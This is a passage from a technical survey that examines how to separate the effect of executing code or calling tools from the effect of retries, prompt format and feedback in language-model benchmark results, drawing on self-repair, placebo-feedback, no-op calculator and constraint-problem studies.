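Programming tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because unit tests (inputs with known correct outputs) can check any number of attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran each program on a task's tests and returned any error message or failed test to the model. The model then explained the fault and wrote a repaired version. The baseline generated the same number of programs, each a fresh attempt. In both arms, a program counted as a success if it passed every test, so the comparison shows whether reading the feedback helped more than starting again.

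Whether repairing programs beat writing fresh ones depended on how the budget was split between initial programs and repairs. On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 wrote 10 programs and repaired each failed one once. Its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote 2 programs and made 10 repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh ones. Across all the splits tested, repair raised GPT-4's pass rate by at most 8% relative to fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only when it started from many programs. Starting from varied programs mattered more than repairing a single program many times.

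Olausson and colleagues also found that repair and fresh sampling tend to succeed on the same tasks. Stronger models repair programs more often on easy tasks, but a new program is also more likely to be right on those tasks, so q in the notation above is high with or without feedback. A study that counted successful repairs without running fresh samples on the same tasks would also attribute to feedback the successes that a retry alone would have produced.

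GPT-4's repairs were limited by its ability to work out a good explanation of the fault from an error message. When human programmers replaced GPT-4's explanations with their own, the share of its repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A model using a code tool for mathematics has the same limitation and less information to work with, since an interpreter can report a crash but normally has no correct answer to compare the output with.

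Newer models do somewhat better at repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with fresh sampling on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Repair matched or beat fresh sampling for all but the smallest of the four models, which has 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model solved four more tasks (2.4 percentage points) by repairing and used less than half the tokens. Qwen3 32B scored 92.7% with both methods but used 54% fewer tokens when repairing.

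These results partly revise the 2023 findings, mostly on cost. Accuracy still differs by only a few tasks, and the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully controlled. The fresh samples were generated with randomness and the repairs without it, so the two arms differed in generation method as well as input.

### A placebo for error feedback

A repair prompt usually contains the failed program, evidence of the failure and an instruction to try again. If the repair succeeds, any of the three may be responsible, and so may the extra text alone. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated these parts with a design borrowed from drug trials, in which one arm received feedback in the right format but with no useful content.

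İşcan tested three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The study covered 290 combinations of a model and a task in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. In each arm, the model then wrote four new programs per combination. A combination counted as solved in an arm if at least one of those four programs passed both the visible tests and a further set that no prompt had used.

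| Added to the task description | Cases solved, of 290 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 26 | 9.0% |
| The model's failed program | 8 | 2.8% |
| Up to six failed test cases | 15 | 5.2% |
| The failed program and its failed test cases | 26 | 9.0% |
| The failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 | 3.8% |

Showing a model its own failed program led it to solve fewer cases than letting it start afresh. Fresh attempts solved 25 cases that the model missed when shown the failed program, and missed 7 that it solved when shown the program. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests).

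Adding real test failures to the prompt undid the harm from showing the models their failed program, while adding the same number of generic bullet points, as a placebo, mostly did not. The two prompts had the same layout, instruction and failed programs. With real feedback, the models solved 22 cases that they missed with the placebo, and they missed 7 that they solved with the placebo (p = 0.004). The content of the feedback therefore mattered, but it only brought the models back to the score they got by retrying without seeing the failed program. Each of these two arms solved 26 cases, including 20 that the other missed.

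The prompts with a failed program also contained the sentence "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution." İşcan tested the effect of this sentence in a sixth arm, which added only the sentence to the fresh prompt and solved 23 cases. The sentence may account for three of the lost cases, a difference well within chance, and the failed program for another fifteen. The program also lengthened the prompt from 478 characters to 1,290 on average, so length could have caused some of the harm. A model imitating its earlier mistake is a natural explanation, but the experiment didn't measure what happened inside the models.

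There are reasons to be cautious about these results. İşcan had seen the same two main differences in an earlier run and repeated the test with newly generated programs but the same tasks. The repeat therefore checks whether the differences came from chance in generating the programs, but not whether they came from the choice of tasks. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than real feedback, solving three cases that real feedback didn't, while real feedback solved one that the placebo didn't. Real feedback had seemed to beat fresh attempts on tasks where the old program passed some of its tests, but in follow-up experiments on such tasks, the strongest kinds of feedback showed no advantage over a placebo.

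İşcan kept only cases where eight samples had already failed, which also put fresh sampling at a disadvantage, but it still tied for first place. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and the newer HumanEval results suggest that larger ones make better use of feedback. Reading its errors may help a 70-billion-parameter model a little even if it doesn't help a 1-billion-parameter one.

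For mathematics, the placebo study means that a retry with error messages can beat a single attempt even if the messages contribute nothing. A fresh attempt after each crash, with the failed program hidden from the model, would be a better control than no retry. The studies of GPT-4 Code Interpreter didn't include this control.

### Keeping the program without the interpreter

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio let models keep a working program and revise their answers, but did not let them run anything.

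The task is to reconstruct a hidden formula from examples. The formula adds terms that are each 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Each term has its own switch and depends on three of twelve data bits, and it equals 1 only if the switch and all three bits are on. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 input-output examples, and it has to name the three data bits in the next term. There are 220 possible choices, so a random guess succeeds 0.45% of the time.

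For each example, the model adds up the known terms and compares the sum with the output. If the known terms add up to 1 and the output is 0, the next term must also be 1, so its three bits are all on in that example. Those three bits are among the bits that are on in every such example, and with enough examples they are the only ones left. But with 32 known terms, about half of them switched on in each example, the model has to evaluate roughly 500 terms, and a single mistake can eliminate a correct bit.

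The control experiment began after two Qwen3 models had solved a step with 31 known terms by running a program. The models then received new examples for the next step. They could still see the program and its earlier output but could no longer run code. They could revise their answer up to three times.

Over 500 trials each, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% on its first answer to 0% after its revisions, and the 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.4% (two correct answers). Both scores are at the level of guessing. With the interpreter, the smaller model kept high accuracy at this depth and the larger one was nearly perfect, although the paper shows these scores only in charts. Essentially none of the gain remained without the interpreter, so neither having the right program nor getting more turns can explain it.

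However, this test gave retries little chance to help, because both models were already close to guessing at this depth when they worked without tools from the start. The retry formula multiplies everything by p, so the result is almost zero when p is. Even four different guesses, with a checker to pick out the right one, would succeed only 1.8% of the time. The models also had no new information when they revised, since they got no feedback on whether the first answer was wrong. A fairer test would have used a depth at which the models solved about half the steps unaided.

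A second experiment varied the number of tool calls at a depth of 127 known terms. One call was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter model, so it gained mainly from execution itself. The 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running and revising its code to solve the step reliably. Revision without execution was useless for this model, so its gain can't be divided neatly between execution and revision.

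Much stronger models also failed without tools once the formula was long enough. Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with tools | Opus, no tools | Opus, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

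Four of Sol's six failures with tools at the greatest depth were server errors. The measured gap here between scores with tools and closed-book scores is close to 100 points, and probably almost all of it comes from computation. An answer of three numbers leaves little to misread, and the closed-book scores are too low for a few extra attempts to matter.

MATH problems differ from the circuit task in ways that favour retries. They rarely involve hundreds of nearly identical steps, and the difficulty is often in finding a method, whereas the circuit task uses the same method every time. GPT-4 solved 60.8% of MATH with code forbidden, so it could probably have solved many of the remaining problems with another attempt. The circuit results are good evidence that execution can account for nearly all of a gap, but poor evidence about its share on MATH. Koplow and colleagues say that the depth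 at which models fail depends on the task.

### When removing the tool removes attempts

Turning a tool off can also change how many times a system calls the model. Zou and colleagues' own method, AGPV, has a model break its solution into a sequence of claims and check them in order, with the option of using Python, an algebra library and a constraint solver. When a claim fails, the model redoes the solution from that point and the system checks the new version, for up to three rounds.

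Zou and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using an updated version of the model DeepSeek Flash on the same 170 problems. These are the results for the full system and three of the reduced versions:

| Version | Accuracy | Model calls per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.1% | 19.4 | 154,000 |
| Mathematical tools disabled | 67.1% | 6.7 | 55,000 |
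| No list of claims before checking | 71.8% | 18.3 | 245,000 |
| Checking plan not updated after a correction | 76.5% | 16.0 | 128,000 |

Disabling the tools lowered the score by 10 points, or 17 problems. This drop may reflect more than the loss of exact computation, because the version without tools also made about a third as many calls and used about a third as many tokens. Some of the missing calls would only have written code for the tools. Others would probably have corrected errors that Python would have caught but a check in words missed.

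More calls and tokens don't guarantee a better score. The version without a list of claims used 90,000 more tokens per problem than the full system and scored 5.3 points lower. So exact computation may still account for most of the 10 points. Testing this would require giving the version without tools the same number of calls and tokens and a sensible way to use them, such as solving each problem several times and voting.

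The study by Zou and colleagues comes closest to separating retries from execution feedback when it compares three methods under equal token limits, using the earlier version of DeepSeek Flash. All three methods started from the same answers, 52.9% of which were right. The study's own method and ProgCo-Py check answers with Python, while Self-Refine uses only text. For each limit, Zou and colleagues took the last complete answer a method had produced before reaching it.

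| Method | Up to 40,000 extra tokens | Up to 90,000 | Up to 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine (text only) | 59.4% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| ProgCo-Py (with Python) | 52.9% | 55.9% | 62.9% |
| AGPV (with Python) | 54.7% | 65.9% | 74.1% |

At the smallest token limit, the text-only method beats both methods that use Python. AGPV overtakes it at about 61,000 tokens and leads by 11.7 points at the largest limit. A researcher who tested only one limit could have concluded either that tools help a lot or that they hurt performance.

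Even in this comparison, the methods had equal token limits but did not use equal numbers of tokens. Self-Refine, the text method, stops after three rounds and used about 36,000 tokens per problem on average, so most of its allowance at the higher limits went unused. AGPV led at the 700,000-token limit, but Self-Refine had usually stopped long before reaching it, and the study did not use the remaining tokens to generate more written solutions.

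## Experiments with a tool that returns nothing useful

Disabling the tools in Zou and colleagues' system also removed most of its model calls. One way to avoid this is to use a no-op tool, which returns only a placeholder. The model gets the same prompt as with a working tool and can make the same tool calls. On the bakery problem, a model might send 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 to a calculator. A working calculator returns 74, while a no-op calculator might return an empty result.

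The difference in score between the working tool and the no-op tool should show how much the tool's output contributes. The difference between the no-op tool and the closed-book arm should show the effect of everything else that comes with a tool, such as a different prompt and having to write calls. İşcan's placebo feedback followed the same logic, replacing real test failures with generic advice. The method's weakness is that a model may do worse with a placeholder than with no tool.

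### Seven conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran a detailed experiment of this kind on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini. They used 500 GSM8K questions, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting sentences. One question is how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The distracting sentences give background on clip sales, describe another seller, restate the facts, or report rumours about the sales. None of them changes the answer, 72.

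Each model answered all 2,500 items under seven conditions. Four of these lead step by step from the closed-book arm to the tool arm:

- Chain of thought: the model works through the problem in text.
- Tool-style format: the prompt follows the format for function calling, but there is no tool.
- No-op calculator: the model can call a calculator, which returns only a placeholder.
- Working calculator: the calls return real results.

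The other three are variants of the working calculator. In the one-turn variant, the model can make several tool calls, but only within a single turn. In the correct-answer variant, the calculator returns the right answer to the whole problem, whatever calculation the model sent. The clean-text variant leaves out the distracting sentences.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
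| Chain of thought | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| No-op calculator | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Working calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |
| One turn | 47.72% | 75.88% | 72.88% |
| Correct answer returned | 89.20% | 93.40% | 82.24% |
| Clean text | 52.48% | 79.72% | 76.00% |

### Format, calling procedure and execution

Zhang and colleagues split the measured gap into the differences between neighbouring conditions. If A is accuracy, then

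A(working) − A(chain of thought) = [A(format) − A(chain of thought)] + [A(no-op) − A(format)] + [A(working) − A(no-op)].

The three brackets are the effects of the format, the calling procedure and real execution. In percentage points, they are:

| Model | Format | Calling procedure | Execution | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
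| GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |

Real tool results raised every model's score by more than 20 points, but the procedure for calling the tool lowered it by even more, a loss the paper calls a "tool-use tax". The size of each effect can depend on the order of the steps.

The execution estimates are too large to consist only of arithmetic that the models couldn't do unaided. GPT-4.1-mini got 9.28% of the items wrong with chain of thought, so perfect arithmetic could raise its score by at most 9.28 points, but the execution estimate is three times as large. The same limit is 8.60 points for Qwen3-32B and 14.56 for Qwen3-4B, while their estimates are 24.84 and 21.44. Much of the "execution gain" must therefore be arithmetic that the models do correctly in text but fail to do when a calculator returns nothing.

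GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 items with the working calculator that it missed with the placeholder. The net gain was 694 items, so it must also have missed 86 with the calculator that it solved with the placeholder. One possible reason is that it sent the calculator a wrong expression and copied the result, whereas with the placeholder it had to work out the answer itself.

### How often chain of thought would have been enough

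Of the items that each model solved with the working calculator but not with the no-op one, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share that the model also solved with chain of thought. They call this share the capability overlap.

| Model | Items the calculator helped with | Also solved with chain of thought | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 673 | 603 | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 669 | 629 | 94.0% |
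| GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 744 | 95.4% |

They conclude that most of the calculator's benefit was redundant. This is right for GSM8K, but the percentages are high largely because the questions are easy. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.72% of all items with chain of thought, so even a random selection of items would show an overlap of about 91%. The actual figure is only slightly higher, and items that a model can solve with a calculator are probably easier than average anyway. The overlap could be much lower on a test where chain of thought fails half the time.

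Comparing the tool arm directly with chain of thought is more informative, and the paper's error counts make this possible. GPT-4.1-mini missed 585 items with the working calculator and 232 with chain of thought. It missed 177 items both ways, or 30.3% of those it missed with the calculator. It therefore solved 408 items only with chain of thought and 55 only with the calculator. The difference is 353 items, which is the measured gap of 14.12 points.

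GPT-4.1-mini solved 55 items (2.2% of the test) with the calculator but not with chain of thought. It also solved 19 of these with the placeholder, which leaves 36 items (1.4%) where the calculator's output seems to have made the difference. The same calculation gives 40 items (1.6%) for Qwen3-32B and 70 (2.8%) for Qwen3-4B. These counts may still be too high, because the models might have solved some of the items with a second attempt in text.

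### Can a placeholder be worse than no tool?

The no-op score affects two of the three estimates, in opposite directions. Suppose a misleading placeholder lowered GPT-4.1-mini's no-op score by m points. Without that effect, the calling procedure would have lowered the score by 37.92 − m points and execution would have raised it by 27.76 − m. If m were 12.64, a third of the gap between the no-op and tool-style scores, the execution gain would be about 15 points.

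The sum of the two effects equals the difference between the working calculator and the tool-style format with no tool, so it doesn't depend on the placeholder. The sum is −10.16 points for GPT-4.1-mini, −2.80 for Qwen3-32B and −32.76 for Qwen3-4B. It is the safer result from the experiment, but it doesn't separate the effect of execution from that of the calling procedure.

The printed prompts suggest that m could be large. The closed-book prompt instructs the model to write out its calculation before anything else. The tool prompt instructs it to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". It must then give its final answer, followed by a brief explanation. A model that follows the tool prompt has therefore written little or no working when the tool returns the placeholder, and must answer before explaining anything.

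The model loses both the tool's results and its own written intermediate results, as in Gao and colleagues' test of PAL without an interpreter. A large part of the 37.92 points that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the calling procedure may therefore come from the missing chain of thought rather than from difficulty writing a call.

The number of calls supports this reading. With the no-op calculator, the three models averaged between 1.02 and 1.22 calls per item, so they usually called it once, got the placeholder and answered. The control would be fairer if the model were told to do the arithmetic in text when the calculator returned nothing, or if both tool conditions required written working before the call.

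A model may also trust a useless result. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and a calculator's output for each. In the broken condition, the output had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong number of digits. Accuracy fell up to 47 points below the best score without a tool, and the models tended to copy the wrong output and make up a justification for it.

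With step-by-step reasoning, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Cohere's Command-R+, and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4. These results don't give a value for m, because newer models may copy wrong outputs less often, and models are more likely to copy a wrong number than an obvious placeholder. But they show that one sentence in the prompt can change the score with a useless tool by 35 points, which is more than any of the execution estimates above.

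Placeholders don't always do this much harm. Zhang and colleagues ran the same conditions on HotpotQA, where the tools search and read passages as well as calculate. GPT-4.1-mini scored 85.66% in the tool-style format, 84.87% with no-op tools and 86.44% with working ones. Most HotpotQA answers are short facts, so the model can often answer without doing a series of calculations first. If placeholders were confusing in themselves, the score should have fallen more. The contrast fits the explanation that the models did badly on GSM8K because they had no written working to rely on.

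### Extra turns

The one-turn variant gives a rough estimate of how much further turns add after the model has seen a result. Going from one turn to several raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 3.72 points, from 72.88% to 76.60%, and Qwen3-4B's by 4.36 points. Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower with several turns (75.76%) than with one (75.88%), a difference of three items.

These estimates measure how much the models gained from the turns they chose to take, and they took very few. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 1.45 calls per item when it had several turns and 1.37 when it had one. For the Qwen models, the averages differed by 0.02 or less. With the two conditions so similar, one would expect a small effect even if another turn would have been useful.

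The models seem to have stopped too early. In 51% to 70% of the items they got wrong with the working calculator, they had made too few successful calculations to complete the reference solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier that runs whenever the model tries to answer and can make it call the calculator again. On questions outside its training data, the classifier raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%. A version that also asked for reasoning in words before the next call reached 74.88%, compared with 82.64% for chain of thought on the same questions.

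A forced extra turn can help a weak model far more than the one-turn comparison suggests, and restoring some written reasoning helps further. The same treatment recovered about 4 points for Qwen3-32B and less than 1 for GPT-4.1-mini. It isn't a clean test of retries, because the classifier learned partly from which training questions the model could solve with chain of thought.

### A calculator that always returns the right answer

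A tool that returned the correct answer raised Qwen3-4B's score by 37.12 points, from 52.08% to 89.20%. Zhang and colleagues treat this gain as an upper bound on computation-related losses. But the ordinary calculator already did exact arithmetic, so very little of this gain can come from preventing arithmetic errors. The model must often have sent a wrong or incomplete expression. If it forgot the returned loaves in the bakery problem and sent 200 − 93 − 39, the ordinary calculator would return 68, but this tool would return 74 and hide the mistake.

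GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.24% in this condition, 8.48 points below its score with chain of thought. One likely reason is that the tool returned the correct final answer even when the model needed an intermediate result. A model that calls the tool to compute 93 + 39 and receives 74 may then treat 74 as the sum and subtract it from 200.

The breakdown by type of distracting text is consistent with this. On the paraphrased questions, GPT-4.1-mini made 2.15 calls per item and scored 76.40%. On the other four versions, it made between 1.19 and 1.27 calls per item and scored between 82.60% and 85.40%. The model probably used the extra calls to request intermediate results, and each time the tool returned an answer to a different question. The condition therefore doesn't give an upper limit on what a reliable calculator could achieve.

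### Distracting text and the choice of a calculator

Four fifths of the items contained distracting text, and the paper presents the loss from tool use as a problem that arises under such noise. Its results for the 500 original questions show the same loss without the noise:

| Model | Chain of thought | Tool-style format | No-op | Working | Execution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0% | 85.8% | 34.4% | 51.2% | +16.8 |
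| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 80.0% | 53.4% | 77.6% | +24.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2% | 88.2% | 48.2% | 75.4% | +27.2 |

Chain of thought beat the working calculator by 39.8, 16.4 and 17.8 points here, slightly more than on the full set for each model. The distracting text mainly lowered the chain-of-thought scores, which made the tool arm look a little better. It hardly changed the execution estimate for the two stronger models, but raised it by 4.6 points for Qwen3-4B. Consistent with this, removing the distractors in the clean-text variant changed GPT-4.1-mini's score with the calculator by less than a point.

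The small effect of the format on Qwen3-4B is less stable. Over all items, the effect was −0.60 points, compared with −12.84 for Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a rigid format more easily disrupts the larger model's stronger reasoning. But the smaller model lost 5.2 points on the original questions. Its average change was near zero because it did better in the tool-style format on two of the distracting versions.

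The choice of tool probably matters much more than the distractors. A calculator evaluates an expression, and these models usually sent it only one per problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PAL also scored below chain of thought when Codex could write only a single expression, but above it when Codex could write a full program.

A negative gap with a calculator is therefore weak evidence about code interpreters. In Python, a model can name each quantity and set out the solution in steps, so the code includes some of the working that a bare expression leaves out. The calling procedure could also affect performance differently, since a model that writes one program has less to coordinate than one that has to split its sums into separate calls.

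GSM8K also gives exact execution little chance to help, because its problems need only a few steps of basic arithmetic. The results would probably differ on a task with hundreds of calculations, such as the circuit problems in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, where models' accuracy collapsed on long formulas unless they could run code. The execution estimate comes from a calculator and easy questions, so it is a poor guide to what an interpreter adds on hard calculations and is probably too low for them. For GSM8K itself, the placeholder makes the estimate too high.

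### Corrupted output from image tools

A related control for models that crop and enlarge images is to return the wrong part of the picture. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every crop that six models requested with a random one from the same image. On one benchmark, a model called Thyme scored 48.9% without the tool, 55.2% with it and 56.2% with random crops, so it kept its whole gain even when the output was useless. DeepEyes also scored about the same with random crops, but it had gained almost nothing from the tool. It seems to get many answers right without useful crops. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, found that when DeepEyes answered correctly on V*, a test of finding small objects in large images, only 57% of its tool use had captured an object that the question asked about. For another model, Mini-o3, the tool raised the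 V* score only from 82.3% to 87.8%, but random crops lowered it to 23.6%. Mini-o3 often kept requesting new crops, and it hit the limit on calls in 84.8% of runs. Making the models answer at the limit recovered only part of such losses.

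## Recent models scored with and without tools

In 2026, researchers compared models with and without tools on problems that require a long search through possible answers, as well as on the easy GSM8K questions of the placeholder experiment. On the search problems, the measured gap can exceed 50 points, but part of it comes from answers that the models without tools never finished or that the grading script couldn't read.

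### Large gaps on constraint problems

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 329 problems about arranging things under set rules. One type involves placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no queen attacks another. Another involves finding a given number of points in a network that are all connected to each other. The model must either give a valid arrangement or state that none exists. About 69% of the problems have a solution.

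In the tool arm, the models could run Python, including solvers that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Each run could have up to eight rounds of tool calls, but the prompt did not include this limit.

The grading avoids most of the problems of comparing strings. A solver adds the model's arrangement to the original rules and checks that they all hold, so any valid arrangement counts. When a model's answer is that no arrangement exists, the grader checks only whether that is correct, so a lucky guess earns full credit.

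The last two columns below count runs that hit a length limit, gave an unreadable answer or failed at the limit on rounds.

| Model | No tools | Tools | Gap | No usable answer, no tools | No usable answer, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14.0 | 55 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | +21.2 | 87 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +34.9 | 128 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52.0 | 18 | 2 |
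| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | +8.5 | 1 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 | 137 | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 | 0 | 9 |

The paper's headline gain of 28 points is the average for six models it classes as frontier. The average over all twelve models is about 20 points.

### Missing answers in the closed-book arm

GPT-5.5 solved 46 more problems with tools than without, but 55 of its runs without tools were too long to finish. Among runs with a usable answer, it was right 80% of the time without tools and 83% with them. Counting only those runs also shrinks the gap to about 9 points each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, but the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 stays at 51 points.

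These smaller gaps are probably too small, because a model is most likely to run out of tokens on the hardest problems. The full gaps are too large as a measure of what a network cannot compute unaided, since a higher limit might have let it finish. The nominal limit of 16,384 tokens presumably applied to each call to the model, which would allow more tokens for a tool run with several rounds than for a single closed-book answer. It also can't have constrained every model equally, because Qwen3.6 Plus averaged 51,783 tokens per closed-book answer.

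Most of Gemini's missing answers, by contrast, were ones the script found but couldn't parse. This happened in 56 closed-book runs and never with tools. If those answers were right as often as Gemini's usable ones (70%), they would account for 39 of the 70 problems in the gap between its scores with and without tools.

The parser had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5's tool arm. The model was supposed to finish by calling a submission command, but in 88 runs it didn't. For those runs, Pati and colleagues had a fallback script that looked for an answer in the model's last message, and 67 of the answers the script found were correct. If the evaluation had counted all 88 runs as wrong, GPT-5.5 would have scored 60.5% with tools, and its measured gap would have been −6.4 points instead of +14.0.

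GPT-OSS-120B's small loss with tools is the net result of two larger changes. Without tools, it usually claimed that a problem had no solution. It was right on 95% of the unsolvable problems but solved only 15% of the solvable ones. With tools, it was right on 71% of the unsolvable problems and solved 21% of the solvable ones. It therefore found about 14 more valid arrangements but got credit for about 24 fewer unsolvable problems, and the credit it lost may have been for little more than guesses.

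### Rounds of tool use

Pati and colleagues also replayed the recorded tool runs and counted only those that succeeded within fewer rounds. GPT-5.5 reached 41.0% within two rounds, 63.2% within four and 80.9% within eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 6.1%, 33.7% and 70.5% at the same limits. Submitting the answer seems to use a round, so two rounds leave room for about one program.

With a limit of four rounds, GPT-5.5 would have scored lower with tools than closed-book. The replayed scores are lower bounds, because a model that knew it had only four rounds would probably waste fewer of them. Even so, much of the gain on these problems came after the first program. Some of the later rounds fixed faulty code and others ran further searches, and the replay can't separate their effects.

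### Do tools replace reasoning?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, and it ran without extended thinking, the long reasoning that many models write before they answer. Without tools, it correctly judged in 72.0% of cases whether a solution existed, but it usually failed to produce a valid one. Pati and colleagues argue that the solver did computation that a longer chain of thought could have done, and that tool use and reasoning effort are partly interchangeable.

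With tools, GPT-5.5's reasoning fell from 8,849 to 2,018 tokens per problem, and Opus 4.7's fell from 2,185 to 191. GPT-5.5's runs also cost about half as much.

But Sonnet and GPT-5.5 are different models, so the comparison may reflect other differences between them. GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing from the tool, even though it wrote only 504 tokens per closed-book answer, which left plenty of reasoning for a tool to replace. A better test would run Sonnet with and without the tool, with thinking on and off in each case. If the argument is right, Sonnet could have got many of its 52 points by reasoning in text.

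The choice of problems may also have lowered Sonnet's score without tools. The benchmark included only problems that at least one of the six frontier models, including Sonnet, had failed. On an easier set of 266 problems, Sonnet scored 75.2% without tools and 89.8% with them. The average gap for the six models on that set was about 8 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 10.9 points lower with tools.

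### No average gain on TIDE-Bench

*TIDE-Bench* gave eight models 500 problems from each of three mathematics datasets: GSM8K, MATH and Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad problems. The models could call Python up to five times. These are the changes in percentage points when they had tools:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −8.4 |
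| GPT-4o | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.8 | −1.8 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.8 | −8.8 | −2.8 |
| Average of all eight | −3.3 | −2.4 | −0.6 |

More than half of the average loss on GSM8K comes from SearchR1, a model trained to use a search engine, which lost 14.2 points. The other losses are mostly small, but it's surprising that tools didn't help, because the token limits favoured the runs with tools. Closed-book answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, while the limit with tools was 4,096 for all but one model.

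Tools could add little on GSM8K and MATH because GPT-5 already scored 94.8% and 98.4% without them. High baseline scores don't explain the Omni-MATH result, since GPT-5 scored only 63.8% there without tools. The explanation in *TIDE-Bench* is that code helps only when the model can first turn the problem into a correct procedure. A constraint problem is already a list of rules, so turning it into a program is fairly mechanical, and the solver then does most of the computation. An olympiad problem may require the model to find an idea before it can write a useful program.

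Grading may have affected which problems *TIDE-Bench* included. To remove easy GSM8K questions, *TIDE-Bench* ran Qwen3-4B without tools and kept the 500 on which it did worst. On MATH, where all 500 starting problems were kept, the same model scored 49% in this screening and 93.8% in the main experiment. Some settings differed, but the main experiment allowed fewer tokens, which should have lowered the score. The scores probably differed because a language model graded the main experiment, while a stricter script graded the screening. If so, some GSM8K questions may have been kept because the script couldn't parse the model's answers, rather than because the questions were hard.

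### Having a tool and using it

The models also used Python at very different rates. GPT-5.5 ran about two programs per problem on MathConstraint. On *TIDE-Bench*, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.005 Python calls per problem across six datasets, three of them factual, which is at most 17 calls in 3,000 problems. Yet it solved 42 fewer Omni-MATH problems with tools than without. Even if every call had ruined a correct answer, the calls would explain less than half of this loss. The rest must come from chance or from the different prompt, whose format had also lowered scores in the no-op experiment.

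Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, also found lower scores with tools on BeyondAIME, a test of hard competition problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0% without tools and 58.0% with a Python tool available, though it almost never called the tool (its average calls per problem rounded to 0.00). A smaller version scored 4 points lower with the tool and averaged 0.07 calls per problem.

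A measured gap therefore averages over problems where the model used the tool and problems where it didn't. If u is the share of problems with at least one call, then

gap = u × d_used + (1 − u) × d_unused,

where d_used and d_unused are the average changes in accuracy on the two groups. Suppose that code raises accuracy by 20 points where the model calls it, but the model calls it on only 10% of problems. If nothing changes on the rest, the gap is 2 points. A reader could take this to mean that the model needs little help with computation, when it may simply have failed to ask for it.

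Dividing the gap by u recovers the 20 points only if an unused tool has no effect, and for Qwen3-30B-Thinking the unused tool accounts for essentially all of the 8-point loss. The model also chooses when to call the tool. If it does so mainly on problems that are hard for it, the gain on those problems is weak evidence of the gain on the others.

Getting a model to use its tool can be easy. In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted one sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, proposing to solve the problem with several Python calls. The share of solutions with code rose from 50% to 90% on 100 problems. Without that sentence, a comparison of scores with and without the tool would have included many more solutions where the model had the tool but didn't use it.

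### Two models at 99.2%

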